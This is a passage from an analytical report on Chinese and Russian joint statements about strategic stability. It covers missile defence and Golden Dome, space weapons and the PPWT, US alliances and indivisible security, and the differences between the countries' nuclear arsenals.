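Defences that can stop about ten warheads make almost no difference if an opponent fires several hundred. But if the country with the defences attacks first and destroys most of the opponent's missiles on the ground, the defences might stop nearly all of the rest, which makes attacking first look safer.

The offence–defence link follows from the same reasoning. A government that accepts a limit on its missiles needs to know that enough of them would survive a first strike and get past the other side's defences. It cannot know this if the other side may build as many interceptors as it likes.

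How well missile defences can stop retaliation depends heavily on the number of warheads and interceptors. In a hypothetical example, a first strike destroys 90% of the opponent's warheads. The attacker has 44 interceptors, roughly the number the United States keeps in Alaska and California, and fires four at each incoming warhead. Each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, so all four miss one time in sixteen. The defence therefore stops about 94% of the warheads it engages, but it runs out of interceptors after eleven warheads.

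| Warheads before the strike | Warheads that survive it | Get through after the strike | Get through if the opponent fires everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | fewer than 1 (0.4 on average) | about 50 |
| 320 | 32 | about 22 | about 310 |
| 1,550 | 155 | about 145 | about 1,540 |

China had roughly 60 intercontinental missiles in the mid-2010s, and New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

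China does not publish how many of its warheads can reach the United States, so the example uses 320, assuming one missile with one warhead in each silo at three missile fields. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) counts 110 silos at Hami, 120 at Yumen and 90 at Yulin. The figure of 320 may be too high, because some silos are probably empty, or too low, because it leaves out submarines and mobile missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon put China's whole stockpile, including shorter-range weapons, in the low 600s. Even if all of those could reach the United States, only about 50 would get through after the strike.

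The defence can stop up to eleven surviving warheads, which corresponds to a force of 110 before the strike, and any beyond that get through. To fire four interceptors at every survivor, the United States would need 128 interceptors against the Chinese force of 320 and 620 against the Russian one. On these assumptions, the existing American defence was a serious problem for China when Xi and Putin signed the 2016 statement. It is a smaller problem for China now, and it has never been much of a problem for Russia. Putin made the same distinction in 2001, when he said that Russia, unlike other nuclear powers, could overcome missile defences.

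The example probably overstates what the attacker could do. Destroying 90% of a force is very hard if part of it is at sea or on trucks. Even with 60 warheads, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one gets through, and few leaders would knowingly take that risk. The interceptors may also succeed much less than half the time. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. No system has yet been shown to stop even a single warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

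Decoys are one difficulty for the defence. If each of the six surviving warheads travelled with four convincing decoys, the defence would face 30 objects and could engage only 11, so about four of the warheads would get through. Still, Chinese planners cannot count on American interceptors failing, and they have to allow for improvements over the decades a missile stays in service.

### THAAD, Aegis Ashore and conventional strike

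The two systems that Xi and Putin named in 2016 fit this scenario less well than the interceptors in Alaska, which they did not name. The United States maintained that THAAD was meant only for North Korean missiles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin slam US missile shields*. That October, in *Statement by Ambassador WANG Qun, Director-General of the Arms Control Department*, Wang (2016) told a UN committee that deploying THAAD in South Korea would severely undermine China's security interests and warned that China would take "necessary measures". The United States installed a battery there the following year.

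THAAD's interceptors hit shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, so they could not stop a Chinese missile on its way to the United States and add nothing to the 44 interceptors in the worked example. The better argument against THAAD is that its radar could observe some Chinese missiles soon after launch and help interceptors elsewhere tell warheads from decoys. It is doubtful how much this would help, because the silo fields at Hami and Yumen are more than 2,000 kilometres from South Korea and missiles from there would head north. THAAD looks like a minor threat to China's second-strike capability, though Beijing may also have objected to what it meant for South Korea's alliance with the United States.

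Russia has a somewhat better case against Aegis Ashore, which the United States operates in Romania and Poland and has justified by the threat from Iran. The system fires the SM-3, an interceptor for missiles of less than intercontinental range. But in 2020, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, the US Missile Defense Agency tested a newer version, the SM-3 Block IIA, against an intercontinental missile, though it had not developed the interceptor for that purpose. The test succeeded, which made it harder for Washington to argue that its regional defences were irrelevant to Russia's long-range forces.

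The two European sites are badly placed to intercept Russian missiles aimed at the United States, because those missiles would mostly fly over the Arctic. The interceptors could matter more on ships near the American coast, where the United States can station as many as it can afford now that the ABM Treaty has ended. Lair and colleagues estimate that each interceptor costs nearly $30 million, so closing the gap of several hundred interceptors in the Russian case would be expensive but conceivable.

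Conventional precision weapons affect how many warheads survive a strike. If a strike destroys 90% of the Chinese force of 320 warheads, 32 survive and 22 get through US defences. If it destroys 95%, 16 survive and about six get through. The United States would need nearly 70 more interceptors to get the same result from defences alone. A slightly more effective strike can therefore reduce retaliation more than a large expansion of missile defences. A leader who would never start a nuclear war might also be tempted to strike with conventional weapons, and the country attacked would then have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

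So Xi and Putin had good reason to list Prompt Global Strike alongside missile defence, but the charge was premature as a description of American capabilities. The project never produced a conventional weapon with global range. Its successors, hypersonic missiles for the US Army and Navy, have much shorter ranges, and a conventional warhead has to land extremely close to a hardened silo to destroy it.

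The United States has a similar worry about its own territory. The missile defence analyst Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy could now attack the country with conventional guided weapons and achieve a strategic effect without necessarily provoking nuclear retaliation. He said Golden Dome is partly meant to defend against such attacks.

### What Golden Dome changes

For two decades American governments said that missile defences for US territory were meant to counter North Korea and perhaps Iran, and that they would rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. President Trump's order of January 2025, which started Golden Dome, dropped this distinction. The National Defense Strategy of 2026, as quoted by Space War, refers to options to "cost-effectively defeat large missile barrages".

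China and Russia also object to plans for destroying missiles before launch. Their 2025 statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argued that Golden Dome would encourage weapons for the "left-of-launch defeat" of missiles and their supporting infrastructure. In May 2026, they described the project as aimed at missiles at every stage of flight "and before they are launched", according to The Standard. These plans are their most direct evidence that Washington plans attack and defence together. But the plans alone do not show that the United States intends to strike first at a major power, because it could plan to hit a few North Korean launchers without planning to disarm Russia.

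The programme has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, set out two stages on 17 September. The first, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second, due in 2035, will add new technology such as directed energy. On 19 November a Pentagon official confirmed both dates and specified summer 2028 for a first working capability, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). An earlier Arms Control Association analysis notes that a new interceptor for the silos in Alaska and California is not due until 2030, so the worked example should still roughly apply in 2028.

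Cost estimates differ widely, partly because nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the finished system would contain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the aims of Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Guetlein maintains that outside estimators misunderstand the design, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. In November Senate appropriators asked for an independent estimate. They support the project but objected to the Pentagon's request for only $398 million in regular funds for 2027 and $17.1 billion through a one-off budget bill.

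About 60% of the CBO's total is for interceptors in space, which would hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads or decoys. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO calculated that the United States would need 7,800 of them in orbit to engage ten missiles launched at once. Drag would bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for twenty years would take roughly 30,000.

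The numbers are so large because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. Lair and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how many satellites would be needed against different opponents. In one case, a North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds, probably a shorter burn than North Korea can achieve today, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres per second. If detecting the launch and deciding to fire take 30 seconds, the interceptor has 70 seconds left and must start within 280 kilometres of the missile. The satellites pass over a band of the Earth about 1,400 times as large as a circle of that radius. The United States would therefore need about 1,400 satellites to keep one in range at all times, and more than 5,600 to counter four missiles launched together.

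For the 110 silos at Hami, the same model gives about 27,000 satellites if the missiles burn for 190 seconds. Starlink, the largest existing constellation, has about 10,500. The 27,000 figure assumes one shot at each missile, and two shots would double it. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, has liquid fuel and burns for longer, which gives interceptors more time to reach it. About 2,600 satellites would cover a field of 34, but that estimate assumes interceptors can arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile would have released most of its warheads.

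An opponent could also make the task much harder by building missiles that burn out faster. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5% heavier. If the missiles at Hami burned out that quickly, the defence would need about 130,000 satellites under their model. Guetlein told Congress in April that the United States would not produce such space interceptors if they proved unaffordable, Aviation Week reported. Development continues, however. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

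In 2025, China and Russia accused the United States of seeking "strategic invulnerability". They may have been right about the ambition, but the United States is far from achieving it. Lamb and Grego don't expect any defence to be able to handle a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. The CBO estimated the cost of a missile defence system and likewise found that either country's current nuclear forces could overwhelm it.

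A first strike changes this, as in the worked example. Lamb and Grego list the smaller attacks that a limited defence might be built to stop. A coercive strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and an unauthorised launch from one Russian submarine could involve about 100 warheads. They also include "ragged retaliation", whatever a country can still fire after a first strike. A defence that could reliably stop 60 or 100 warheads could also stop the 32 that survive in the Chinese case. Even if the United States sincerely built it to guard against accidents and blackmail, it could put China's deterrent in doubt. Russia's deterrent would be less vulnerable because 155 warheads would survive.

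The emphasis on protecting leaders is easier to justify. If a surprise attack cannot kill the people who would order retaliation, they have less reason to launch on an early and possibly false warning. On the narrow concept of stability, this makes a crisis safer, and China and Russia have weak grounds to object, since they complain about "decapitating" strikes against themselves. But interceptors around Washington look much like the beginnings of a national missile defence.

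### The American case and the replies to it

North Korea is the strongest part of the American case for missile defence. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that it may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each. American leaders cannot be sure of deterring its government in every crisis, and few would tell voters they had chosen to leave the United States undefended. In June 2016 China and Russia dismissed such threats as pretexts, which was hard to justify even then because North Korea had already tested four nuclear devices.

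A defence against North Korea need not be global or include thousands of weapons in orbit. The War Zone suggests that cheaper ground-based systems could deal with a small North Korean attack, though they could not intercept missiles while their engines are burning. Lamb and Grego are more doubtful about the existing ground-based system. Even with planned improvements, they do not expect it to be reliable against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures for the next 15 years. If they are right, the current system protects Americans less well than Washington says, and so threatens China less than Beijing fears.

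American officials also argue that they are responding to Russian and Chinese programmes. In his order, Trump cited rivals' new delivery systems, according to PBS (2026). General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, said that China was investing heavily in such threats and that a government has a responsibility to protect its citizens from them. China and Russia say that the American programmes came first, and Putin presented his new weapons in 2018 as an answer to American defences.

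There is good evidence that American defences have influenced the design of Russian missiles. Lair and colleagues mention reports that Russia gave its Topol-M missile a shorter burn time to make it harder to intercept. Putin has also suggested that the Sarmat can reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding most American radars and interceptors. It is less clear that defences have determined the size of Russia's arsenal, which stayed broadly within the New START limits for years. Based on the worked example, a country with 60 warheads should build up roughly as China has, but China may have had other reasons for doing so. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, believes that China's silo fields are meant to upset American force planning.

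An expensive defence that does not work could still contribute to an arms race because, as the CBO observed, the strategic consequences depend on how capable an opponent believes the system is. China has to decide now, before anyone can tell how well Golden Dome will perform, what missiles it will have in 2035, and the cautious choice is to build more. The statements are therefore more convincing about arms race stability than about an imminent danger of a first strike.

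China and Russia also have missile defences. Russia still operates the system around Moscow that the ABM Treaty allowed, with nuclear-armed interceptors, and China has repeatedly tested interceptors against missiles in mid-flight since 2010. In the 2019 statement, in the version circulated by the United Nations, the two countries asked nuclear powers to stop the "unrestricted development" of global missile defence. This wording permits their own defences, because neither country has a global system. The distinction has some merit, since defending one city could not stop an American retaliatory strike with hundreds of warheads. But the United States cannot easily judge how far the Chinese programme will go, because China publishes very little about it.

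### What the PPWT would ban

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but allows conventional ones. The PPWT would close this gap. Under the 2014 version, states would promise not to place any weapon in outer space or use or threaten force against other members' objects there. A weapon would count as placed in space if it orbited the Earth at least once, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or was stationed in space permanently. The treaty would clearly ban Golden Dome's space interceptors, but not the interceptors in Alaska, which only pass through space on the way to a target.

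One of the two main US objections to the draft treaty since 2008 is that it contains no system of verification. In the 2014 version, China and Russia left this to a possible later protocol. Verification would be hard anyway, because many satellites have more than one use. When Saltzman said in February 2026 that rivals had "already put interceptors in space", a Space Force spokesperson explained that he meant anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and air, and China's SJ-21, a satellite with a grappling arm. Of these, only the SJ-21 is in space. It could remove debris or disable another country's satellite, and it would be difficult to write a definition that allowed the first use and banned the second.

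The second objection is that the draft treaty would not stop anyone from developing, testing or stockpiling ground-based anti-satellite weapons. China and Russia both have such weapons, and these would be their most obvious way to attack American interceptors in orbit. Lair and colleagues cite a 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended space interceptors at about one-fortieth of the interceptors' cost. The PPWT would thus ban the interceptors that worry China and Russia while letting both countries keep the means to counter them. China and Russia would have to promise not to use their weapons against other members' satellites, but a state preparing for war might not feel bound by that promise.

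This objection is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the United States would have trouble with a wider ban too. An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can usually hit a satellite, and in 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with a modified SM-3 interceptor. A treaty against every ground-based weapon that could reach a satellite would therefore also cover much of the American missile defence system.

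In the meantime, China and Russia promote a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. The pledge is a political commitment, with no inspections and no agreed definition of a weapon. It covers only the first placement, so it no longer restrains anyone once one country has deployed a weapon in orbit, or another country claims that it has.

### What China and Russia have done in space

China's anti-satellite test of January 2007 left more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, many of which are still in orbit. After Russia's test of November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter from the fragments. Neither test would have violated the PPWT, because each country launched its weapon from the ground at its own satellite.

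The United States announced in April 2022 that it would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and that December the UN General Assembly asked other countries to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against the resolution. Both had already proved their own weapons, so any advantage a test ban gives to countries that have done so would have gone to them too.

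Lair and colleagues also describe ground-based lasers that can dazzle satellites. Russia has deployed one type with its mobile missile divisions to hide the missiles from American reconnaissance, and China appears to have developed something similar. Hiding missiles helps them survive, which is good for stability on the narrow concept. But the same lasers could blind the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack, and a government that loses those satellites in a crisis may assume that an attack is coming. For this reason, Lair and colleagues regard attacks on satellites as far more dangerous than countermeasures that only make missiles harder to stop, such as shorter burn times.

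A nuclear weapon in orbit would be the extreme case. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing one for use against satellites, which Putin denied. An explosion in low orbit could destroy a whole constellation of satellites, partly through the immediate pulse and partly through lingering radiation. It would be effective against space-based interceptors, but it would also damage Russian, Chinese and civilian satellites.

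On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution from the United States and Japan that called on states to respect the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and not to develop such weapons. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the draft was selective. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover weapons of every kind in space, but it did not get enough votes.

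The amendment was consistent with what the two countries had said since 2008. But Russia could have accepted the narrower text, which largely repeated an obligation it already had, and kept asking for a wider one. Its veto makes it harder to treat the campaign against space weapons as a matter of principle. China's abstention is more ambiguous because it neither opposed Russia nor endorsed the veto. Three weeks later, in Beijing, Xi and Putin again called for negotiations on the PPWT.

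## Why do the statements treat US alliances as a threat to stability?

The United States can station missiles, radars and bombers near China or Russia only where another country allows it. China and Russia therefore count American alliances as part of the military balance. They also make the political argument that states should not increase their own security by reducing their neighbours' security. The military argument has some merit, but the political one relies on a principle from European diplomacy that the two governments quote only in part.

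### What allies add to American power

China and Russia set out the military argument in their 2025 statement. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a nuclear power that gains "permanent footholds" near a rival's frontier and brings in offensive, defensive and "versatile" weapons, while its allies contribute bases, aircraft and conventional missiles. All of these could support the first strike that the two governments fear. Even if the alliance is purely defensive, planners in Beijing and Moscow have to consider what the weapons could do if its intentions changed.

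"Versatile" probably refers to equipment such as Typhon, a US Army launcher. It can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit targets on land, or SM-6 missiles, which can also shoot down aircraft and some missiles.

Putin made the argument most starkly on 21 February 2022, three days before he invaded Ukraine. He said that ballistic missiles based near Kharkiv could reach Moscow in seven or eight minutes and hypersonic ones in four or five, and compared this to a knife at the throat. The United States had no such missiles in Ukraine and had offered a month earlier to discuss a mutual commitment not to put any there.

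Flight times depend heavily on the type of missile. The American base at Iwakuni in western Japan is about 1,500 kilometres from Beijing. A ballistic missile would cover that distance in about ten minutes, but a Tomahawk, which flies at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, would take an hour and forty minutes. A ballistic missile from Montana would reach Beijing in about half an hour, sooner than the Tomahawk from Japan. For decades, American submarines have been able to fire nuclear missiles from much closer waters, so allied bases did not create the danger of a very fast nuclear strike. They mainly add conventional weapons, which a president might be more willing to use.

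Allied sensors may matter more than allied missiles. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must pass between islands held by Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and Japan's navy tracks them there. If Japan and the United States can follow the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, China's second-strike capability is weaker. This is probably the best argument against the alliances under the narrow concept of stability, but China and Russia do not make it in the three statements.

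### Indivisible security, and the half that is missing

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 other states recognised "the indivisibility of security in Europe", meaning roughly that no part of the continent could be safe if another part was not. The Act also affirmed every state's right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance". The Charter of Paris, which formally ended the Cold War in November 1990, also called security indivisible and recognised states' freedom to choose their own security arrangements.

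The members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) later promised not to gain security at others' expense, in a 1994 code of conduct and again in Istanbul in November 1999. The promise appears in the same paragraph of the Istanbul text as each state's right "to choose or change its security arrangements, including treaties of alliance". The signatories added that nobody could treat any part of the OSCE area as a sphere of influence. Russia signed the text, and it endorsed both the promise and the right to choose alliances again at a summit in Astana in 2010.

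Russia based its case against NATO on the promise. In December 2021 it published two draft treaties that would bar NATO from admitting new members, including Ukraine, and require it to withdraw forces stationed in eastern Europe since May 1997. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then wrote to Western governments asking how they meant to honour the promise. He acknowledged that states have the right to choose their alliances but argued that they may not exercise it in a way that harms others. Western governments answered that joining a defensive alliance does not harm anyone's security.

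The OSCE texts do not say which principle prevails if they conflict. Lavrov's reading gives any state that feels threatened a veto over its neighbours' alliances, while under the Western reading the promise places almost no limit on alliances. The Western reading fits the history better. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO eight months before the Istanbul summit, so Russia knew what it was accepting when it agreed that states could "change" their alliances. Under either reading, the Helsinki Final Act forbids the use of force against another state's territory.

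China signed none of these texts and had its own reasons for disliking alliances. A Chinese policy paper of January 2017, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2017), urged Asian countries to "pursue partnerships rather than alliances" and told small and medium-sized countries not to take sides among big ones. Xi made indivisible security part of his Global Security Initiative, a set of principles for international relations that he announced in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. This extended the term from Europe, where it came with a right to choose alliances, to Asia, which had no comparable agreement.

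China and Russia soon applied the idea to Ukraine together. In March 2023 they wrote that a settlement had to respect the "legitimate security concerns of all countries" and prevent "bloc confrontation", according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2023* (2023). In their statement from the May 2026 summit, they again wrote of removing the "root causes" of the crisis. For Russia, these include Kyiv's wish to join NATO, according to Newswav's *Xi and Putin call for Ukraine settlement, condemn Iran strikes*. At the summit, China also described European plans for stronger deterrence as confrontational. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz regard this as China's first public endorsement of the main elements of Russia's hostile policy towards Europe.

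None of the three statements on strategic stability mentions a state's right to choose its alliances. In 2016 Xi and Putin asked states not to form or enlarge alliances that others could see as a threat. China Daily's *Joint boost pledged for world peace* (2016) left out that condition and reported only that states should refrain from expanding alliances. The right to choose alliances matters because, if security is indivisible, Ukraine's security counts as much as Russia's, and the Philippines' as much as China's. A rule based only on whether an alliance worries a great power does not consider the security of the country that wanted the alliance.

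### Missiles after the INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. NATO's members endorsed the charge in December 2018, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The United States was also concerned about China, which had never joined the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

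The US Army took Typhon to the northern Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and left it there. It brought the system to Iwakuni for another exercise in September 2025. In July 2024, Washington and Berlin announced that the United States would start deploying Tomahawks and SM-6s to Germany in 2026, with hypersonic missiles to follow later.

These missiles could do China serious harm in a conventional war, but they are poorly placed to destroy its nuclear forces. The silo fields at Hami and Yumen are more than 3,000 kilometres from Iwakuni, and a Tomahawk has a range of about 1,600 kilometres. The missiles can reach radars, naval bases and command posts in eastern China, as well as bases for missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might attack such a base to destroy its conventional missiles, and Chinese leaders might mistake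 the attack for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. The deployments are therefore a bigger problem for crisis stability than for the survival of China's arsenal.

The objection to missiles stationed abroad also serves China's interests, because China's own missiles can reach American bases from Chinese territory. The United States is across an ocean from China, so it needs an ally's permission to base matching missiles on land within range. A ban on stationing such missiles abroad would therefore restrict the United States heavily while barely affecting China.

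### Submarines and nuclear guarantees

China and Russia have changed their complaint about AUKUS. In 2023 they criticised the plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and told the partners to respect their non-proliferation obligations. In 2025 they objected instead that Australia, which belongs to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone, has military infrastructure that supports US and British nuclear forces.

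The earlier complaint, about nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, is the stronger one. The submarines' reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. International safeguards let a country withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while it powers a submarine, and no state without nuclear weapons has used this exception. Australia is unlikely to build a secret bomb, since it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel and the reactors will arrive sealed, but a less trustworthy government could cite the precedent to withdraw its own material from inspection.

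The 2025 complaint is weaker for now. Up to four American submarines and one British one are due to start rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027, and none of them will carry nuclear weapons. The treaty that created the nuclear-free zone bans the stationing of nuclear weapons but lets each member decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships. The American-Australian station at Pine Gap supports US nuclear forces by relaying data from satellites that detect missile launches, but it opened in 1970. China's objection would become stronger if the US Navy went ahead with plans to put nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines in the 2030s.

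*China and Russia accuse US of raising risk of nuclear war*, Liu's South China Morning Post report on the 2025 statement, lists the sharing of "nuclear technology" with allies among the policies the statement condemns. That phrase fits AUKUS, but NATO's nuclear sharing involves the weapons themselves. By outside estimates, the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, down from a peak of more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1970s. American troops guard the bombs. In a war, allied pilots could drop them from their own aircraft, but only if the US president released them.

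In 2019 China and Russia objected to this arrangement on legal grounds, calling it an "irresponsible approach" to the NPT, which forbids nuclear powers from handing over their weapons or control of them (United Nations, *Letter dated 7 June 2019*, 2019). The United States replies that it hands over nothing in peacetime, that the treaty would no longer apply in a general war, and that Soviet negotiators knew about the arrangement in the 1960s. This reply is legally defensible but awkward, because it means the treaty would lapse when it mattered most.

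By 2025 the two governments were making a military argument instead. They described US plans to use nuclear weapons in "integrated" operations with "formally non-nuclear allies". The second phrase probably refers to South Korea, which agreed with the United States in 2024 on guidelines for combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear operations. The United States has had no nuclear weapons in South Korea since 1991, so extended deterrence there consists of a promise of protection, joint planning, and visits by bombers and submarines.

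Under the narrow concept of strategic stability, NATO's nuclear bombs are poorly suited to a first strike because there are too few to disarm Russia and the aircraft would take hours to arrive. They could still make a crisis more dangerous. Because they are stored in a handful of known vaults, Russia would have a reason to attack early, and NATO to disperse or use them first.

### The allies' answer

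American allies say that they strengthened their defences in response to Russian and Chinese actions. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO had no combat units permanently stationed in the Baltic states or Poland. It sent four multinational battlegroups there in 2017 and set up four more further south after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Finland stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War but joined in April 2023, more than doubling the alliance's land border with Russia. Japan decided in December 2022 to acquire missiles able to hit bases on foreign soil, four months after Chinese missiles landed in its exclusive economic zone. The Philippines opened four more sites to American forces in 2023 while Chinese coast guard ships were harassing its vessels.

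The allies' account is well supported for the last decade, but less so for the years before it. NATO took in ten countries between 1999 and 2004, when Russia was not threatening them militarily, and in April 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members. Russia invaded Georgia that August. Eastern Europeans would say the invasion proved they were right to want protection, while Russians would say the declaration provoked it. Both accounts may be partly true, because even a purely defensive measure can frighten the other side, but that fear does not justify attacking a country that has not joined the alliance.

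Second, the allies argue that American protection has kept them from building their own nuclear weapons. Of the more than thirty countries with a US nuclear guarantee, only Britain and France have such weapons. In a 2014 statistical study, *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientists Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

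Such statistics have limits, because very few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons and nuclear powers do not choose their allies at random. Nuclear powers may protect countries that never wanted a bomb, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. They also tend to protect countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, and that would make guarantees look less effective than they are.

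US guarantees have discouraged some allies from building nuclear weapons, both by reassuring them and by giving Washington protection it could threaten to withdraw. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew an American division, and gave it up when Washington threatened to end the alliance. Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that West Germany also gave way to American threats to withdraw protection. France built nuclear weapons despite its US guarantee, partly because its leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

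The evidence therefore supports the allies' claim that guarantees reduce proliferation, provided that allies believe the guarantees and the United States is willing to use its leverage. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons, although the US guarantee was still in force. Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin in November 2026 may have added to allies' doubts. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that his trip raised new questions among allies about his closeness to Putin. In the summit declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents promised talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but did not mention alliances, nuclear guarantees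 or weapons based abroad.

On this evidence, China and Russia's demands conflict. In May 2026, in the translation by Friends of Socialist China, they called for an end to extended deterrence and also asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch European countries that were showing an interest in nuclear weapons. If the United States ended extended deterrence, Japan, South Korea, Poland and others would have much more reason to consider acquiring nuclear weapons. China would probably be less safe as a result, because Japan and South Korea are close to it.

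### Nuclear weapons in Belarus

In the UN's English translation of their declaration of 21 March 2023, Xi and Putin state that "none of the nuclear Powers may deploy nuclear weapons outside their national territories" and that "all nuclear weapons deployed abroad must be withdrawn". The sentence closely resembles an article in the draft treaty that Russia offered the United States in December 2021.

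When Putin announced the Belarus deployment on 25 March, he said Russia had already equipped ten Belarusian aircraft to carry the weapons and would finish a storage site by 1 July. The two defence ministers signed the arrangements on 25 May, and on 16 June Putin said the first warheads had arrived. In December, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said the deliveries had ended in October. Satellite images show a site near Asipovichy that looks like a storage depot for warheads, but no public evidence proves that any are inside.

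Putin defended the decision by saying that the United States had done the same in Europe for decades. He added that Russia would keep control of the weapons and so was not breaking its non-proliferation obligations. NATO defends nuclear sharing with essentially the same argument, which Russia had long rejected. The comparison with NATO is fair, but it does not reconcile the decision with the declaration Putin had just signed.

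China publicly restated the rule against deploying nuclear weapons abroad without acknowledging that Russia was about to break it. It did not criticise Russia, but it was not quite as silent as PISM suggests. On 27 March its foreign ministry referred to the five nuclear powers' declaration against nuclear war and called for diplomacy over Ukraine. Four days later the Chinese diplomat Geng Shuang told the UN Security Council that all nuclear powers should refrain from deploying nuclear weapons abroad and withdraw those already there.

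Russia went further in December 2024, when it signed a treaty with Belarus that allows it to use nuclear weapons in that country's defence. This amounts to extended deterrence. A year later Russia and Belarus announced that the Oreshnik, a Russian ground-launched intermediate-range missile, was on duty in Belarus, from where it can reach two nuclear powers, Britain and France. Five months later, Xi and Putin condemned "certain" nuclear powers for stationing missiles of this type abroad and called for the abolition of extended deterrence.

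## Do China and Russia follow the same nuclear policy?

China and Russia sign the same statements but have different nuclear policies. Russia keeps an arsenal about as large as America's and names several situations in which it might use nuclear weapons first. China has a much smaller arsenal and promises never to use it first. The two countries are most alike in fearing that they could lose their weapons before they can retaliate. China's forces have also become more like Russia's since 2016.

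### Two large arsenals and a growing one

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates the size of the three arsenals as of January 2026. It counts a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

| Warheads | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
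| Deployed part of the stockpile | 1,796 | 1,770 | 34 |
| Retired but still intact | 1,020 | 1,342 | none or very few |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The number 34 rests partly on private remarks by American officials about submarine patrols. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) can account for a stockpile of 620 only by assuming that China has made up to 160 warheads for its new silos. Estimates of Russia's forces will also become less reliable, because Moscow last released data under New START in 2022.

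Russia has about 1,800 warheads for shorter-range weapons, while the United States has 200 and China perhaps 100. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues believe Moscow is modernising its nuclear forces partly to make up for weaker conventional ones (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*).

The two countries also keep their weapons at different levels of readiness. Russia's long-range missiles in silos and on submarines carry their warheads and can launch within minutes. China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. It says it keeps a "moderate" level of alert until the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, orders a higher one.

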